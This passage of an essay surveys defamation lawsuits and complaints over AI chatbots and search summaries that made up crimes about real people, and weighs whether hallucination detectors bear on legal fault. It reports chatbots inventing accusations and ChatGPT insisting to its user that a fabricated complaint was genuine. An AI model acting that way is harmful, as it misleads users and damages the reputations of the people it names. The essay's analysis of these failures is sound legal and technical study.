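5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters. ChatGPT produced one, which made Walters the treasurer and chief financial officer.
6. When he asked about news reports of the case, ChatGPT told him that its knowledge ended in September 2021. When he later objected that its answer had nothing to do with the document, it insisted that the complaint against Walters appeared to be genuine.

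Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo without web search, so in the second chat the model had only the link to summarise. The link contains the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint". The model's first reply was correct, but it changed its answer as soon as Riehl repeated the request.

Riehl had the real complaint and knew that Walters had never run the foundation's finances. He looked up the case number ChatGPT had given him, found that it belonged to an unrelated case, and called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. He published nothing. OpenAI's lawyers argue that he never believed the accusation, but they concede in a footnote that for a time he suspected ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters in files that weren't public.

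The next day, Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts again and didn't get the accusation. OpenAI uses this to portray the error as a momentary slip, but two attempts are too few to establish that. If the prompts produced the accusation one time in five, there would be a 64% chance that neither attempt produced it.

### Why OpenAI won

OpenAI asked the Gwinnett County Superior Court to dismiss the case. The court refused in January 2024 without giving reasons, in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. In May 2025, after discovery, Judge Tracie Cason of the same court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, which the law firm Loeb & Loeb sets out in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

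Judge Cason held that the text had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT's output had included statements that it couldn't open the link and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. OpenAI had repeatedly warned Riehl about errors, and he had seen made-up answers from ChatGPT before. The judge added that Riehl had not believed the accusation.

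Walters also failed to prove fault, even by the lower standard of negligence. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it made things up. Judge Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. She also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he needed to prove actual malice, which he could not do without evidence of negligence.

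The third ground was that Walters had suffered no harm. He admitted under questioning that the output had not damaged him and that he was not claiming actual damages. He could not get punitive damages because Georgia requires a plaintiff to ask for a correction first, and he had not done so.

The ruling on fault depended heavily on evidence from OpenAI's expert, who stated that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors, that nobody could predict and prevent all of them, and that checking the accuracy of answers as the model writes them was not technically feasible. Walters presented no expert to dispute this, so the court never had to test whether a practical safeguard existed. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, also objects that if courts measure care by industry practice, OpenAI will nearly always pass, because as the leading company it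 sets that practice. Smaller developers may find the same standard harder to meet.

The facts were also unusually favourable to OpenAI, because the only reader knew the subject, distrusted the answer and checked it. The law firm Haynes Boone lists questions that the case leaves open, such as what happens if many people receive the claim, if they believe it, or if the victim has already complained to the company or can point to concrete losses. A Georgia trial court's decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere. A survey of these disputes by the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), found no report of an appeal as of 15 November 2026.

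### Twenty-two accusations after a warning

Robert (Robby) Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker from Tennessee, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. Unlike Walters, he says he had warned the company beforehand. Judge Adams (2026) refused Google's request to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026.

Starbuck is suing over 22 statements, which he says are complete inventions. Google has not argued that any of them is true. The table groups them by subject.

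| Subject of the false statement | Number | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault, abuse or misconduct, or accusations of it | 9 | 14 August (three), 21 August (two), 26 August, 9 September, 1 October, 9 October |
| Stalking, harassment or other abuse, in some cases of an ex-wife who doesn't exist | 4 | 14, 15, 16 and 19 August |
| Convictions or a criminal record, including for a shooting | 4 | 19 August (two), 9 October, 17 October |
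| Taking part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 | 4 | 15, 20, 21 and 27 August |
| Lying about having served in the military | 1 | 14 August |

Google's legal department received written notices from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The earliest of these statements came two days after the second notice. Neither side gave the court copies of the notices, so Judge Adams did not know which false statements they mentioned, if any.

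Some news reports confuse the 22 statements with earlier ones by Bard, Google's first chatbot. Claims Journal, for example, attributes the sexual assault accusations to Bard. According to the opinion, Starbuck found false statements by Bard in December 2023, including one that tied him to a white supremacist, and complained about them publicly on X. Google merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024, a year and a half before the first of the 22 statements. Judge Adams treats the Bard episode as background that may help show what Google knew, and Starbuck isn't seeking damages for it.

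The opinion uses "Google AI" as a collective name for Gemini, the Gemma chatbot and Google's other tools, so readers can't tell which model wrote a given accusation. It also doesn't reproduce the prompts behind the 22 statements, which leaves unclear whether the questions were neutral or leading. The repetition suggests that this was more than a single odd reply, since the claim about the Capitol appears on four different days and Starbuck had earlier accused Meta's chatbot of making it too.

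### What the Delaware court decided

Under Delaware law, Judge Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask whether Starbuck could conceivably win. Federal courts require a plausible case, which is a stricter standard. The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether Google defamed him. It also doesn't decide whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed that it can for this motion only.

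Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anybody who received the statements. He replied that two people, whom he doesn't name, had approached him in 2025 about output from a Google tool, one about assault allegations and the other about the Capitol. He also alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google pointed out that Starbuck calls the system a habitual liar everywhere else. Judge Adams still accepted the number for now, because the system might track its users and might have counted correctly.

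That number is weak evidence because a language model has no record of its conversations with other people unless the developer connects it to one. Without such a record, a precise figure looks like a fabrication. Google's logs, if it kept them, would be far more reliable, and Starbuck can request them in discovery.

On actual malice, Starbuck offered several pieces of circumstantial evidence:

- The two notices to Google's legal department.
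- His posts on X in December 2023 and February 2024, which tagged Google executives and led to an email exchange with an employee.
- Sources that the AI had made up to support its accusations.
- Another "admission" by the AI, this time that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives dislike.

Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, highlights the last of these. Judge Adams called the theory sensational in the opinion but declined, before any discovery, to rule out that the system could inspect its own programming and report on it accurately. Research on models gives little reason to expect this, since Gemma 2 2B was unreliable even when asked whether it knew a name. Google says manipulative prompts produced the admission, which is plausible because chatbots often go along with an accusation in the question.

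The notices are much stronger evidence, because they could show that a person at Google knew about the problem. Judge Adams said Starbuck might be able to prove that the notices identified the same 22 claims, that they reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. She left open whether the legal department counts as responsible.

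Each link will need evidence, and the contents of the notices matter most. If they mentioned only the claim about the Capitol, for example, they would help Starbuck with four of the statements but much less with the invented shooting. A company can know that its product has made a false claim about someone without knowing what the next one will be. But repeated warnings about the same person could make it reckless to leave the product unchanged.

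Google's last argument was that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had not shown any harm. Judge Adams found that Starbuck's fear of an attack on himself or his family was enough at this stage even under Tennessee law, so she did not have to decide which state's law applied.

### A life sentence in a search summary

James (Jimmy) Keene is an author and former FBI informant whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence, then agreed to gather evidence in prison against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. A court later convicted Hall, and Keene had his own conviction expunged.

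Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, contained four false statements about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. On 14 September 2026, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, ruled that most of the case can proceed. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces long passages of the ruling.

| Search | Statement about Keene | Can the claim proceed? |
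|---|---|---|
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | Serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions | Yes |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | Serving a life sentence without parole for murdering three women | Yes |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | Convicted of drug trafficking | No |
| "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" | Serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Yes |

The third statement is close to the truth, given his guilty plea, which may be why it no longer appears. The others seem to fit Hall better, so the summary may have attributed Hall's story to the other man. Each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that, according to Keene, didn't contain the false statement.

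Keene ran the kind of searches that ordinary people make, without asking about crime or pressing the system after a refusal as Riehl did. Relatives, friends and acquaintances also saw two of the statements. But the ruling was again on a motion to dismiss, so Judge Durkin assumed that Keene's account of all this was true.

Keene complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and again after 27 June 2025. He says Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. He filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises the new allegations. On 15 June 2026, an Overview again placed him in Butner serving a life sentence without parole, in nearly the same words as the year before. Later Overviews described him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a former drug kingpin in September. Keene says he never sold guns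 or faced a weapons charge.

According to Bot Mutiny, the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. The repeated Butner statement could help him more than a general warning would. If his third complaint covered that statement, as its timing suggests, Google had notice that it was false almost a year before it reappeared. That still wouldn't prove that anybody responsible for AI Overviews had read the complaint, or that a reliable fix existed. The amended complaint asks for at least $2.5 million in one place and apparently $250 million in another. Google had not yet responded in mid-October 2026.

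### Whether a disclaimer protects the company

Google and OpenAI have both relied on warnings that their AI can make mistakes. A warning can make it unreasonable for a reader to take the text as fact, in which case the text isn't defamatory. It can also be evidence of care, which makes it harder to show that the company was negligent or reckless. Judge Cason accepted both arguments in *Walters*.

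OpenAI could point to an unusually full record of warnings. Riehl had accepted terms of use that warned of incorrect output about real people, once when he opened his account and again when he bought a subscription on the day of the exchange. A line beneath the text box repeated that ChatGPT could be wrong about people. ChatGPT had also responded that it could not read the link. That warning concerned his specific request and was probably more informative than the standard ones.

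In *Keene*, Judge Durkin distinguished *Walters* because Riehl, the user in that case, had chosen to use a chatbot that he knew could invent things, whereas someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts and may not be thinking about AI. Google argued that its Overviews are only a starting point and that readers could check the linked page. Judge Durkin reasoned that a factual statement with a citation suggests that the source supports it, so the link gives readers less reason to look further.

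Google and Keene dispute whether his readers saw a warning. Google says every Overview carries a note that it may include mistakes, while Keene says his lawyers ran test searches and found none. Judge Durkin left this question for later. Judge Adams did the same in *Starbuck*, refusing to assume what Google's warnings said or who had seen them. She also noted that Google had cited no case on how a warning affects a claim of deliberate falsehood. Delaware law differs from Georgia's on another point that helped OpenAI, because a plaintiff in Delaware doesn't have to show that any reader believed the statement.

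There are reasons both to reward warnings and to limit their effect. AEI, a think tank, argues that the *Walters* ruling encourages AI companies to be open about their products' faults. Goldman observes that these lawsuits would be pointless if such warnings always defeated a claim. A general warning also doesn't help readers identify which answers to doubt, because it appears beneath both a correct biography of Michael Jordan and an invented one of the lower-league footballer. The person harmed by a false statement usually hasn't seen the warning or agreed to anything.

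So far, a defendant relying on a warning has won only where the user had seen it many times, had other reasons for doubt and did not believe the answer. No US court in these cases has held that a brief note under a search summary is enough.

### Settled, stalled and smaller disputes

Several other disputes have ended or stalled without a ruling on whether the AI's output was defamatory. In the table, the details of Wolf River, Hood and Starbuck's case against Meta come from 報新聞, those of Battle from Haynes Boone, and those of Grybniak from The Volokh Conspiracy.

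| Dispute | What the AI allegedly said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Starbuck v. Meta (Delaware, 2025) | Starbuck took part in the attack on the Capitol | Settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations |
| Battle v. Microsoft (Maryland, 2023) | Jeffery Battle, a technologist, had received an eighteen-year sentence for seditious conspiracy and making war on the United States | The court sent the case to private arbitration and paused it |
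| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota, 2025) | The state's attorney general was suing this solar company | A federal court returned it to a state court in January 2026 because Google had moved it too late |
| Grybniak v. Google and X (2026) | A federal court had found that Sergii Grybniak committed securities fraud | Newly filed as of June 2026 |
| Brian Hood (Australia, 2023) | Hood, a mayor, had gone to prison for bribery | His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct it, but he did not sue |

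Several of these people have a real connection with the crime, or have nearly the same name as someone who does. Hood was the whistleblower in the bribery scandal. The man convicted of terrorism was Jeffrey Battle, whose first name differs from the plaintiff's only in the order of two letters. Microsoft's Bing search merged documents about the two men. US regulators accused Grybniak of fraud, but the court found only that he had sold unregistered securities, and he settled without admitting anything.

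A false accusation built from true material can be harder to recognise than a complete invention. A reader who checks Hood's name, for example, would find many articles that mention him alongside bribery. Building on true material also makes the legal question more conventional. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, people often sue newspapers for overstating what an official document alleges, which is essentially Grybniak's complaint.

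Arbitration and settlement keep evidence out of public view. Battle's case could have clarified how a company should handle two people with similar names, but it went to arbitration, where findings usually stay private. Meta's settlement with Starbuck doesn't show whether a court would have found its chatbot's statements defamatory or whether the company wanted to avoid the cost of a trial.

Walters, Starbuck and Keene all had an audience before they sued, and the courts treated all three as public figures of some kind. Obscure people may be the subject of false claims just as often or more often, as the experiments on unfamiliar names would suggest, but they have less money for lawyers and fewer acquaintances who will look them up and tell them what they find. The scarcity of obscure plaintiffs is therefore no evidence that false claims mainly affect well-known people.

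### An injunction in Munich

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating certain false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, according to PPC Land. This is the clearest ruling against an AI company so far, though it concerns two companies rather than a person.

Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "scam" to searches for one of the publishers' names. For those searches, the Overview described the company as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps and poor customer service. The court found that nobody had accused these publishers of such things and that the Overview had confused them with other companies.

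The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier in the year, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Google did not correct the text. Google argued that the content was not its own. Search engines have some protection on that basis because they mostly link to other people's pages. The court rejected the argument for AI Overviews, which do more than list links. The Overview about the publishers contained statements that were not in any of the search results.

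This ruling goes further than the American ones because it holds Google directly responsible for the text, but this kind of injunction requires less proof. Under German law, someone seeking to stop a false statement generally doesn't have to prove that whoever published it was at fault. The publishers who sued therefore didn't have to show what anyone at Google knew, and the ruling does little to establish whether Google was careless. The ruling is also provisional, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google is challenging it.

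### Complaints about inaccurate personal data

People in Europe can also complain to a data protection regulator, which avoids several difficulties of a defamation case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data. It covers both true and false information about an identifiable person. The person complaining doesn't have to show that anyone else read or believed the text.

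The best-known complaint of this kind involves a private citizen, unlike the leading American cases. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. These claims were false, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025. It asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the false output and adjust its model.

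Holmen's case resembles the footballer's more than any of the lawsuits does. There was little public information about him, the question was a plain request for a biography, and correct personal details made the invented crime more convincing. But it is a single exchange, and a screenshot can't show whether other users would have received the same answer. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story when asked about him. noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model even if users didn't see it.

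That objection is hard to apply to fabrication. If the model made up the story when Holmen asked, there is no stored statement to erase, and the only remedy is to change how the model responds to his name.

An earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI responded that it could not correct the date and could only block information about the person more broadly. Blocking a name removes true answers as well as false ones, and affects everyone who shares the name.

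Disclaimers matter less under these rules than they did in *Walters*. A joint task force of European data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that telling users that ChatGPT is unreliable is useful but does not by itself satisfy the accuracy requirement. How much more OpenAI would have to do is unsettled, since the regulation requires reasonable steps rather than perfect accuracy.

Both complaints also raise the question of which regulator is responsible. The Austrian authority passed the 2024 complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. noyb directed the Norwegian complaint at OpenAI's American company to try to keep it from being sent to Ireland too. It is unclear whether either complaint has led to a decision.

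## What recognition signals could have prevented, and what they mean for legal fault

Nobody appears to have published a study of the internal states of the models behind these disputes. To judge whether a recognition signal could have prevented a particular false claim, we have to infer its cause from what the user asked, what the model wrote, and how much text about the person existed.

The table sorts the main disputes by their most likely cause. A name check is a familiarity score for the person in the question. A detail check is a probe that scores each name, date or other detail as the model writes it.

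| Likely failure | Dispute | Would a name check fire? | Would a detail check fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biography of an unknown private person | Holmen | Probably | Probably |
| Invented accusations against a person the model recognises | Starbuck | Probably not | For some claims |
| Two people merged into one | Battle, perhaps Keene | Probably not | Probably not |
| Real connection to a crime, but in the wrong role | Hood | Probably not | Probably not |
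| Summary of a document the model had not read | Walters | No, because the question didn't name him | Probably |
| Misread search results | Munich publishers, perhaps Grybniak | Probably not | Uncertain |

The legal category of a false claim is a poor predictor of which check would have prevented it. *AI Defamation*, an online guide from AI Standard of Care, groups Walters's case with Starbuck's dispute with Meta because the AI invented the facts in both. But a model may well recognise Starbuck, who is a public figure, while Walters's name first appeared in ChatGPT's answer.

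### Which check fits which dispute

Holmen's case suits a name check best, since he was a private citizen and the question was who he was. But if the correct details in ChatGPT's answer came from its training text, his name was not completely unfamiliar, and his score might have fallen between those of known and unknown people. A detail check would then have been needed to catch the invented murders and the 21-year sentence.

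In Starbuck's case, the usefulness of a detail check would depend on how specific each accusation was. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes to detect false names, dates, places, quantities and citations. In Judge Adams's summary of the 22 statements, only about four contain an invented number or date, such as a conviction in 2001 or a shooting with a 9mm handgun. Most resemble the claim that several women had accused him of assault, which contains less for such a probe to detect. The full answers probably contained more details, including the made-up sources that Starbuck alleges. A product can catch a made-up source by looking it up, without access to the model's internal state.

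Even a good detector would have missed some of the statements. The best probe on long answers caught 72% of false details while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. At that rate, about six of the 22 statements would still have reached users.

Mix-ups between people are harder to detect because each detail may be true of somebody. The prison sentence in Battle's case was real, so a probe would have been unlikely to flag it. A well-known namesake could even raise the familiarity score. The product needed to check whether two pages described the same person, for example by comparing ages, occupations and the spelling of names.

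Keene's later complaints include a different kind of error. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that a September 2026 Overview reported that he had received a ten-year sentence for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". The ten-year term is correct, but he says he never faced a weapons charge. A useful check would have to flag the weapons claim without flagging the length of the prison term.

In Hood's case, only the role was wrong. *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, by Wang and Musser, mentions a similar error, in which a chatbot accused a court reporter of child abuse when the reporter had only covered such cases. Probes that score individual names and dates are weak at catching such errors.

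In Walters's case, the user supplied only a link, so the question contained no name to check. The same problem arises when a user asks for a list of people who have done something. A product would also need to run the name check on every name the model writes. A detail check might have flagged the invented job titles and case number, but a simpler safeguard would have been a rule against summarising a document that the system hasn't opened.

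The Munich publishers' case also calls for a check outside the model. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, reports that the answer made connections that none of its linked sources contained. Software that compares an answer with its sources could have caught them. In Grybniak's case, xAI's chatbot Grok attributed a claim of fraud to both the US securities regulator and a federal court. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the first attribution seems to be true and the second false. To catch that error, a comparison tool would also have to track who said what.

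### People the model knows somewhat

A name check would probably have helped in only one of these disputes. Walters, Starbuck, Keene and Hood all had some public profile, so a model might recognise their names but lack the fact a user asks for, as in the Karpathy case.

A name check would help obscure people like the lower-league footballer most. Such people seldom sue, so court records understate the check's value.

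In the US, those people also have an easier legal standard to meet, since negligence is usually enough. A private American in Holmen's position could argue that an easy check on the name would have prevented the accusation. Starbuck's technical argument would be weaker, and he would have to meet a stricter standard.

But private people may find it harder to prove harm. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a job applicant who can prove that an employer rejected them because of a chatbot's false accusation has a strong claim. But someone who only hears from a friend that a certain question produces an accusation may not be able to show that anyone else saw it, let alone acted on it.

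### Is it negligent to leave a detector unused?

*Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) gives the most developed account of fault in these cases. It compares negligence by an AI company with negligence in designing a product, where a plaintiff can point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. The article predates most research on recognition signals, but its argument easily extends to them.

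*More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that a program could check that quotations exist in its training data, or stop using quotation marks if it can't do that. It also suggests that the program could automatically recheck an answer whenever a filter finds what looks like an allegation of misconduct.

Volokh based the last suggestion on an exchange with ChatGPT. When he asked for ten American law professors convicted of crimes, it named a real professor and mentioned plagiarism allegations. When he asked for more about the allegations, it apologised and said there were none. He argues that if a follow-up question can produce the correction, the company could perhaps have the program submit that question automatically before the user sees the answer. A probe could perform a similar check with much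 less computation.

The draft also criticises a 100-page OpenAI document on GPT-4 that discusses hate speech, self-harm and planning attacks but never mentions defamation. In product liability cases, a manufacturer's failure to consider a danger can count as evidence against it. This argument has become stronger since 2023. Google already uses probes in Gemini against cyberattacks, so it would find it hard to argue that reading a model's internal states is impractical in a commercial product. It could still argue that false accusations are much harder to detect.

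Detectors also bear on Walters's case. As Judge Adams recounts, the Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had "any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. Obeso and colleagues' probes check answers as the model writes them, which OpenAI's expert had called infeasible. But the probes appeared in 2025, two years after ChatGPT accused Walters, and courts generally judge care by what was possible at the time. This research could help Keene more, because some of the statements he complains about date from the summer and autumn of 2026.

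A defendant could fairly point out that stopping Llama 3.3 70B whenever a probe fired eliminated more than half of its correct answers. Volokh accepts that a plaintiff should lose if an alternative design is infeasible or spoils too much of the product. Applying a detector only to accusations would block far fewer correct answers, but nobody seems to have published error rates for that task. A plaintiff's expert would probably have to measure them on the defendant's model during discovery.

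The plaintiff may also have to show that the detector would have prevented the statement at issue. If a court asks whether that is more likely than not, a detector that catches 72% of false details seems sufficient, unlike one that catches 40%. But even if the average is 72%, the rate could be much lower for vague accusations, the kind many plaintiffs complain about.

Volokh acknowledges that judges and juries without technical training might have to assess complicated claims about which designs are feasible. They would also have to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, which researchers haven't agreed on. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm alert, interprets the *Walters* ruling as showing that the court was unwilling to punish a company for a problem the company was actively trying to solve. On that view, working on detectors might count in a company's favor even if it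 doesn't use them yet.

In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) would give companies more protection. They argue that some hallucinations are inevitable and a few are desirable, so the law should leave "breathing space" for them. Under their proposal, the law would treat companies as distributors of information, like bookshops, if they warned users about the risk of hallucinations and kept search records for a limited time. These records would help plaintiffs prove who saw a statement.

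A distributor is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the material is defamatory. If a product's detector gave an accusation a high risk score and the product displayed the accusation anyway, a plaintiff could argue that the score gave the company reason to know. The company could answer that most flags are wrong when false claims are rare, so a single flag gives it little reason to know.

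### Is an internal signal a form of knowledge?

Public figures who sue must also prove actual malice, which is a human state of mind. Suppose a probe gives the sentence "the senator took bribes" a 90% chance of being false, and the product displays it anyway. The model's internal state contains evidence against the sentence, but no employee knows about that evidence.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns against reading phrases like "the model knew it was lying" literally, since an AI system doesn't act consciously or with purpose.

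More importantly, legal fault depends on the company's state of mind. Discussing Starbuck's complaint, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) points out that the knowledge or recklessness must be Google's, not the AI's. Judge Adams notes that there is little case law on how to trace such a state of mind to the responsible people when an AI system wrote the text.

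According to Jotwell's summary, Volokh thinks courts are unlikely to find actual malice merely because a company released a program it knew would sometimes produce falsehoods.

A risk score falls between general awareness that chatbots make mistakes and a complaint about a specific claim. It applies to one sentence but doesn't identify what is wrong with it. The human decisions around the score are much better evidence of fault. For example, engineers may have seen in tests that the model regularly invents crimes for people with low familiarity scores, and managers may then have turned off a detector because it made the product decline to answer too often. Test reports and emails could document those decisions. Whether the decisions were reckless would depend on the error rates and alternatives that the people involved knew about.

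The case for legal fault is considerably stronger once a company has been notified of a false claim. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh cites a Supreme Court case about a newspaper whose staff never listened to tapes that could have disproved its story. The Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. An AI company that receives a credible complaint could rerun the question, see how often the accusation recurs, and check whether its detector flags it. If the responsible employees can run these checks and choose not to, their inaction resembles the newspaper's.

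This argument works without recognition signals, because an employee can read the false statement and look for evidence of it. A detector mainly weakens the defence that nothing could be done. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Judge Adams found no binding authority requiring that explanation at such an early stage, but the question is likely to come up again when the court considers evidence.

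Some scholars think current rules fit AI poorly. Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, suggests that the lack of a human actor may require a different way of assessing fault, and asks whether actual malice means anything when a machine produces the statement. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes extending negligence to economic and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Under rules like these, fault would depend more on whether a detector could have prevented the false claim than on any employee's beliefs.

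### Why a chatbot's confession isn't a measurement

Starbuck also relies on what Google's AI wrote about itself. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes one reply in which Gemini describes a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. Calvert highlights another, in which the AI wrote that Google had engineered it to damage people like Starbuck.

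The Volokh Conspiracy calls such admissions "red herrings" and doubts that they are evidence of the facts at all. The way models work supports that view, because a model writes about itself the same way it writes about Starbuck, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. If a user has accused it of bias over several messages, a confession is a likely continuation whether or not it is true. The model has no special access to Google's internal emails or to the reasons for its design.

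An expert measuring an internal state instead applies a formula fixed beforehand, such as a trained probe, and compares the score with scores for people whose status is already known, which also gives an error rate. Another expert using the same model and prompt should get nearly the same score. A confession can change with the user's wording or with chance, and it comes with no error rate. Follow-up answers don't even err in a consistent direction. ChatGPT withdrew the plagiarism allegation when Volokh asked about it, but it insisted to Riehl that the invented complaint against Walters was genuine. Its statement to Volokh that it had made a "further review" was only more generated text, not evidence that any review had taken place.

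An expert could test Gemini's confession by repeating the conversation with a liberal activist, a footballer and an invented person in place of Starbuck. If the model generates the claim that Google engineered it to harm all three, the original confession is no evidence of a plot against Starbuck. If it generates the claim only about Starbuck, that would justify looking further, but the cause could still be articles about his lawsuit in the training text or search results.

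A probe might show that a model internally represented an accusation as doubtful, but it couldn't show why Google left the problem in place. An expert would also need the exact model version and prompt, because a newer model may represent the same name differently. If Google no longer has them, a measurement on today's Gemini would be only indirect evidence about the answers from 2025.

### How companies might respond to liability

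Legal fault matters only if companies can be liable in the first place. Section 230, a US law, protects online services from most claims over content that others provide. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, argues that language models probably fall under this protection because they remix and predict speech. Volokh disagrees because the program itself creates the false statement. According to Jotwell, his reading is persuasive, but Congress may step in to protect the industry if a few companies lose in court.

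Liability could encourage companies to build better detectors, but a badly designed rule could discourage them. If courts treated every high risk score as knowledge, a company that measured the risk would be worse off than one that never measured it. Lawyers might then advise companies not to keep scores at all. A negligence rule avoids much of this problem if failing to investigate a known danger also counts against the company.

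Companies could also block particular claims after a complaint. The draft in The Volokh Conspiracy describes a filter that checks each answer against a table of assertions the company knows to be false. Employees would add an entry after confirming a complaint, without changing the model. Volokh expects such a filter to block some harmless sentences and miss some reworded accusations, but argues that the law should require only reasonable steps. He would put the burden on the company to show that filtering is impractical, but would not require it to investigate a genuine dispute over what a credible source reported.

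Such a filter fits Keene's case well, because the claim about a life sentence in Butner came back a year later in nearly the same words. It fits Starbuck's less well. If Google had blocked claims of sexual misconduct about him after 14 August 2025, and claims that he took part in the Capitol attack after they first appeared the next day, it would have blocked nine of the 17 later statements. The other eight include the claim about the shooting, which nobody could have listed in advance. A broader rule could withhold any accusation against a person who has complained unless a reliable source supports it.

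Recognition signals are more useful for people who have not complained, because a filter built on complaints does not protect a footballer who has never seen the accusation.

Blocking the whole name, the remedy OpenAI described in the Austrian complaint, is easier to build but much cruder. It could hurt the people it is meant to protect, since authors and radio hosts like Keene and Walters need the public to find them. But powerful people with good lawyers might welcome a block, because it would also hide accurate reports of misconduct.

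Companies might simply decline more questions about people. MTSU's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* argues that developers can't review every sentence as a newspaper can, so the threat of damages would push them towards blunt tools. The threshold formula from the discussion of detectors shows why. In the earlier example, with harm 99 times the benefit, the threshold was 99%. But liability makes the company pay for the harm, while most of the benefit goes to its users. If the company counts only a tenth of that benefit, its threshold becomes

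$$\frac{99}{0.1+99} \approx 99.9\%$$

It would then allow one error in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, and would withhold many more true accusations, including ones about politicians.

That risk is one reason some people favour immunity. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, perhaps the strongest case for protecting companies is that AI output is valuable as a tentative start to research. Volokh still rejects a broad privilege, because many readers will not treat the output as tentative. A narrower protection could cover accusations that a product shows with a reliable source about the right person. Companies would then have less reason to hide a politician's real conviction, but would still not be protected if their product invented one.
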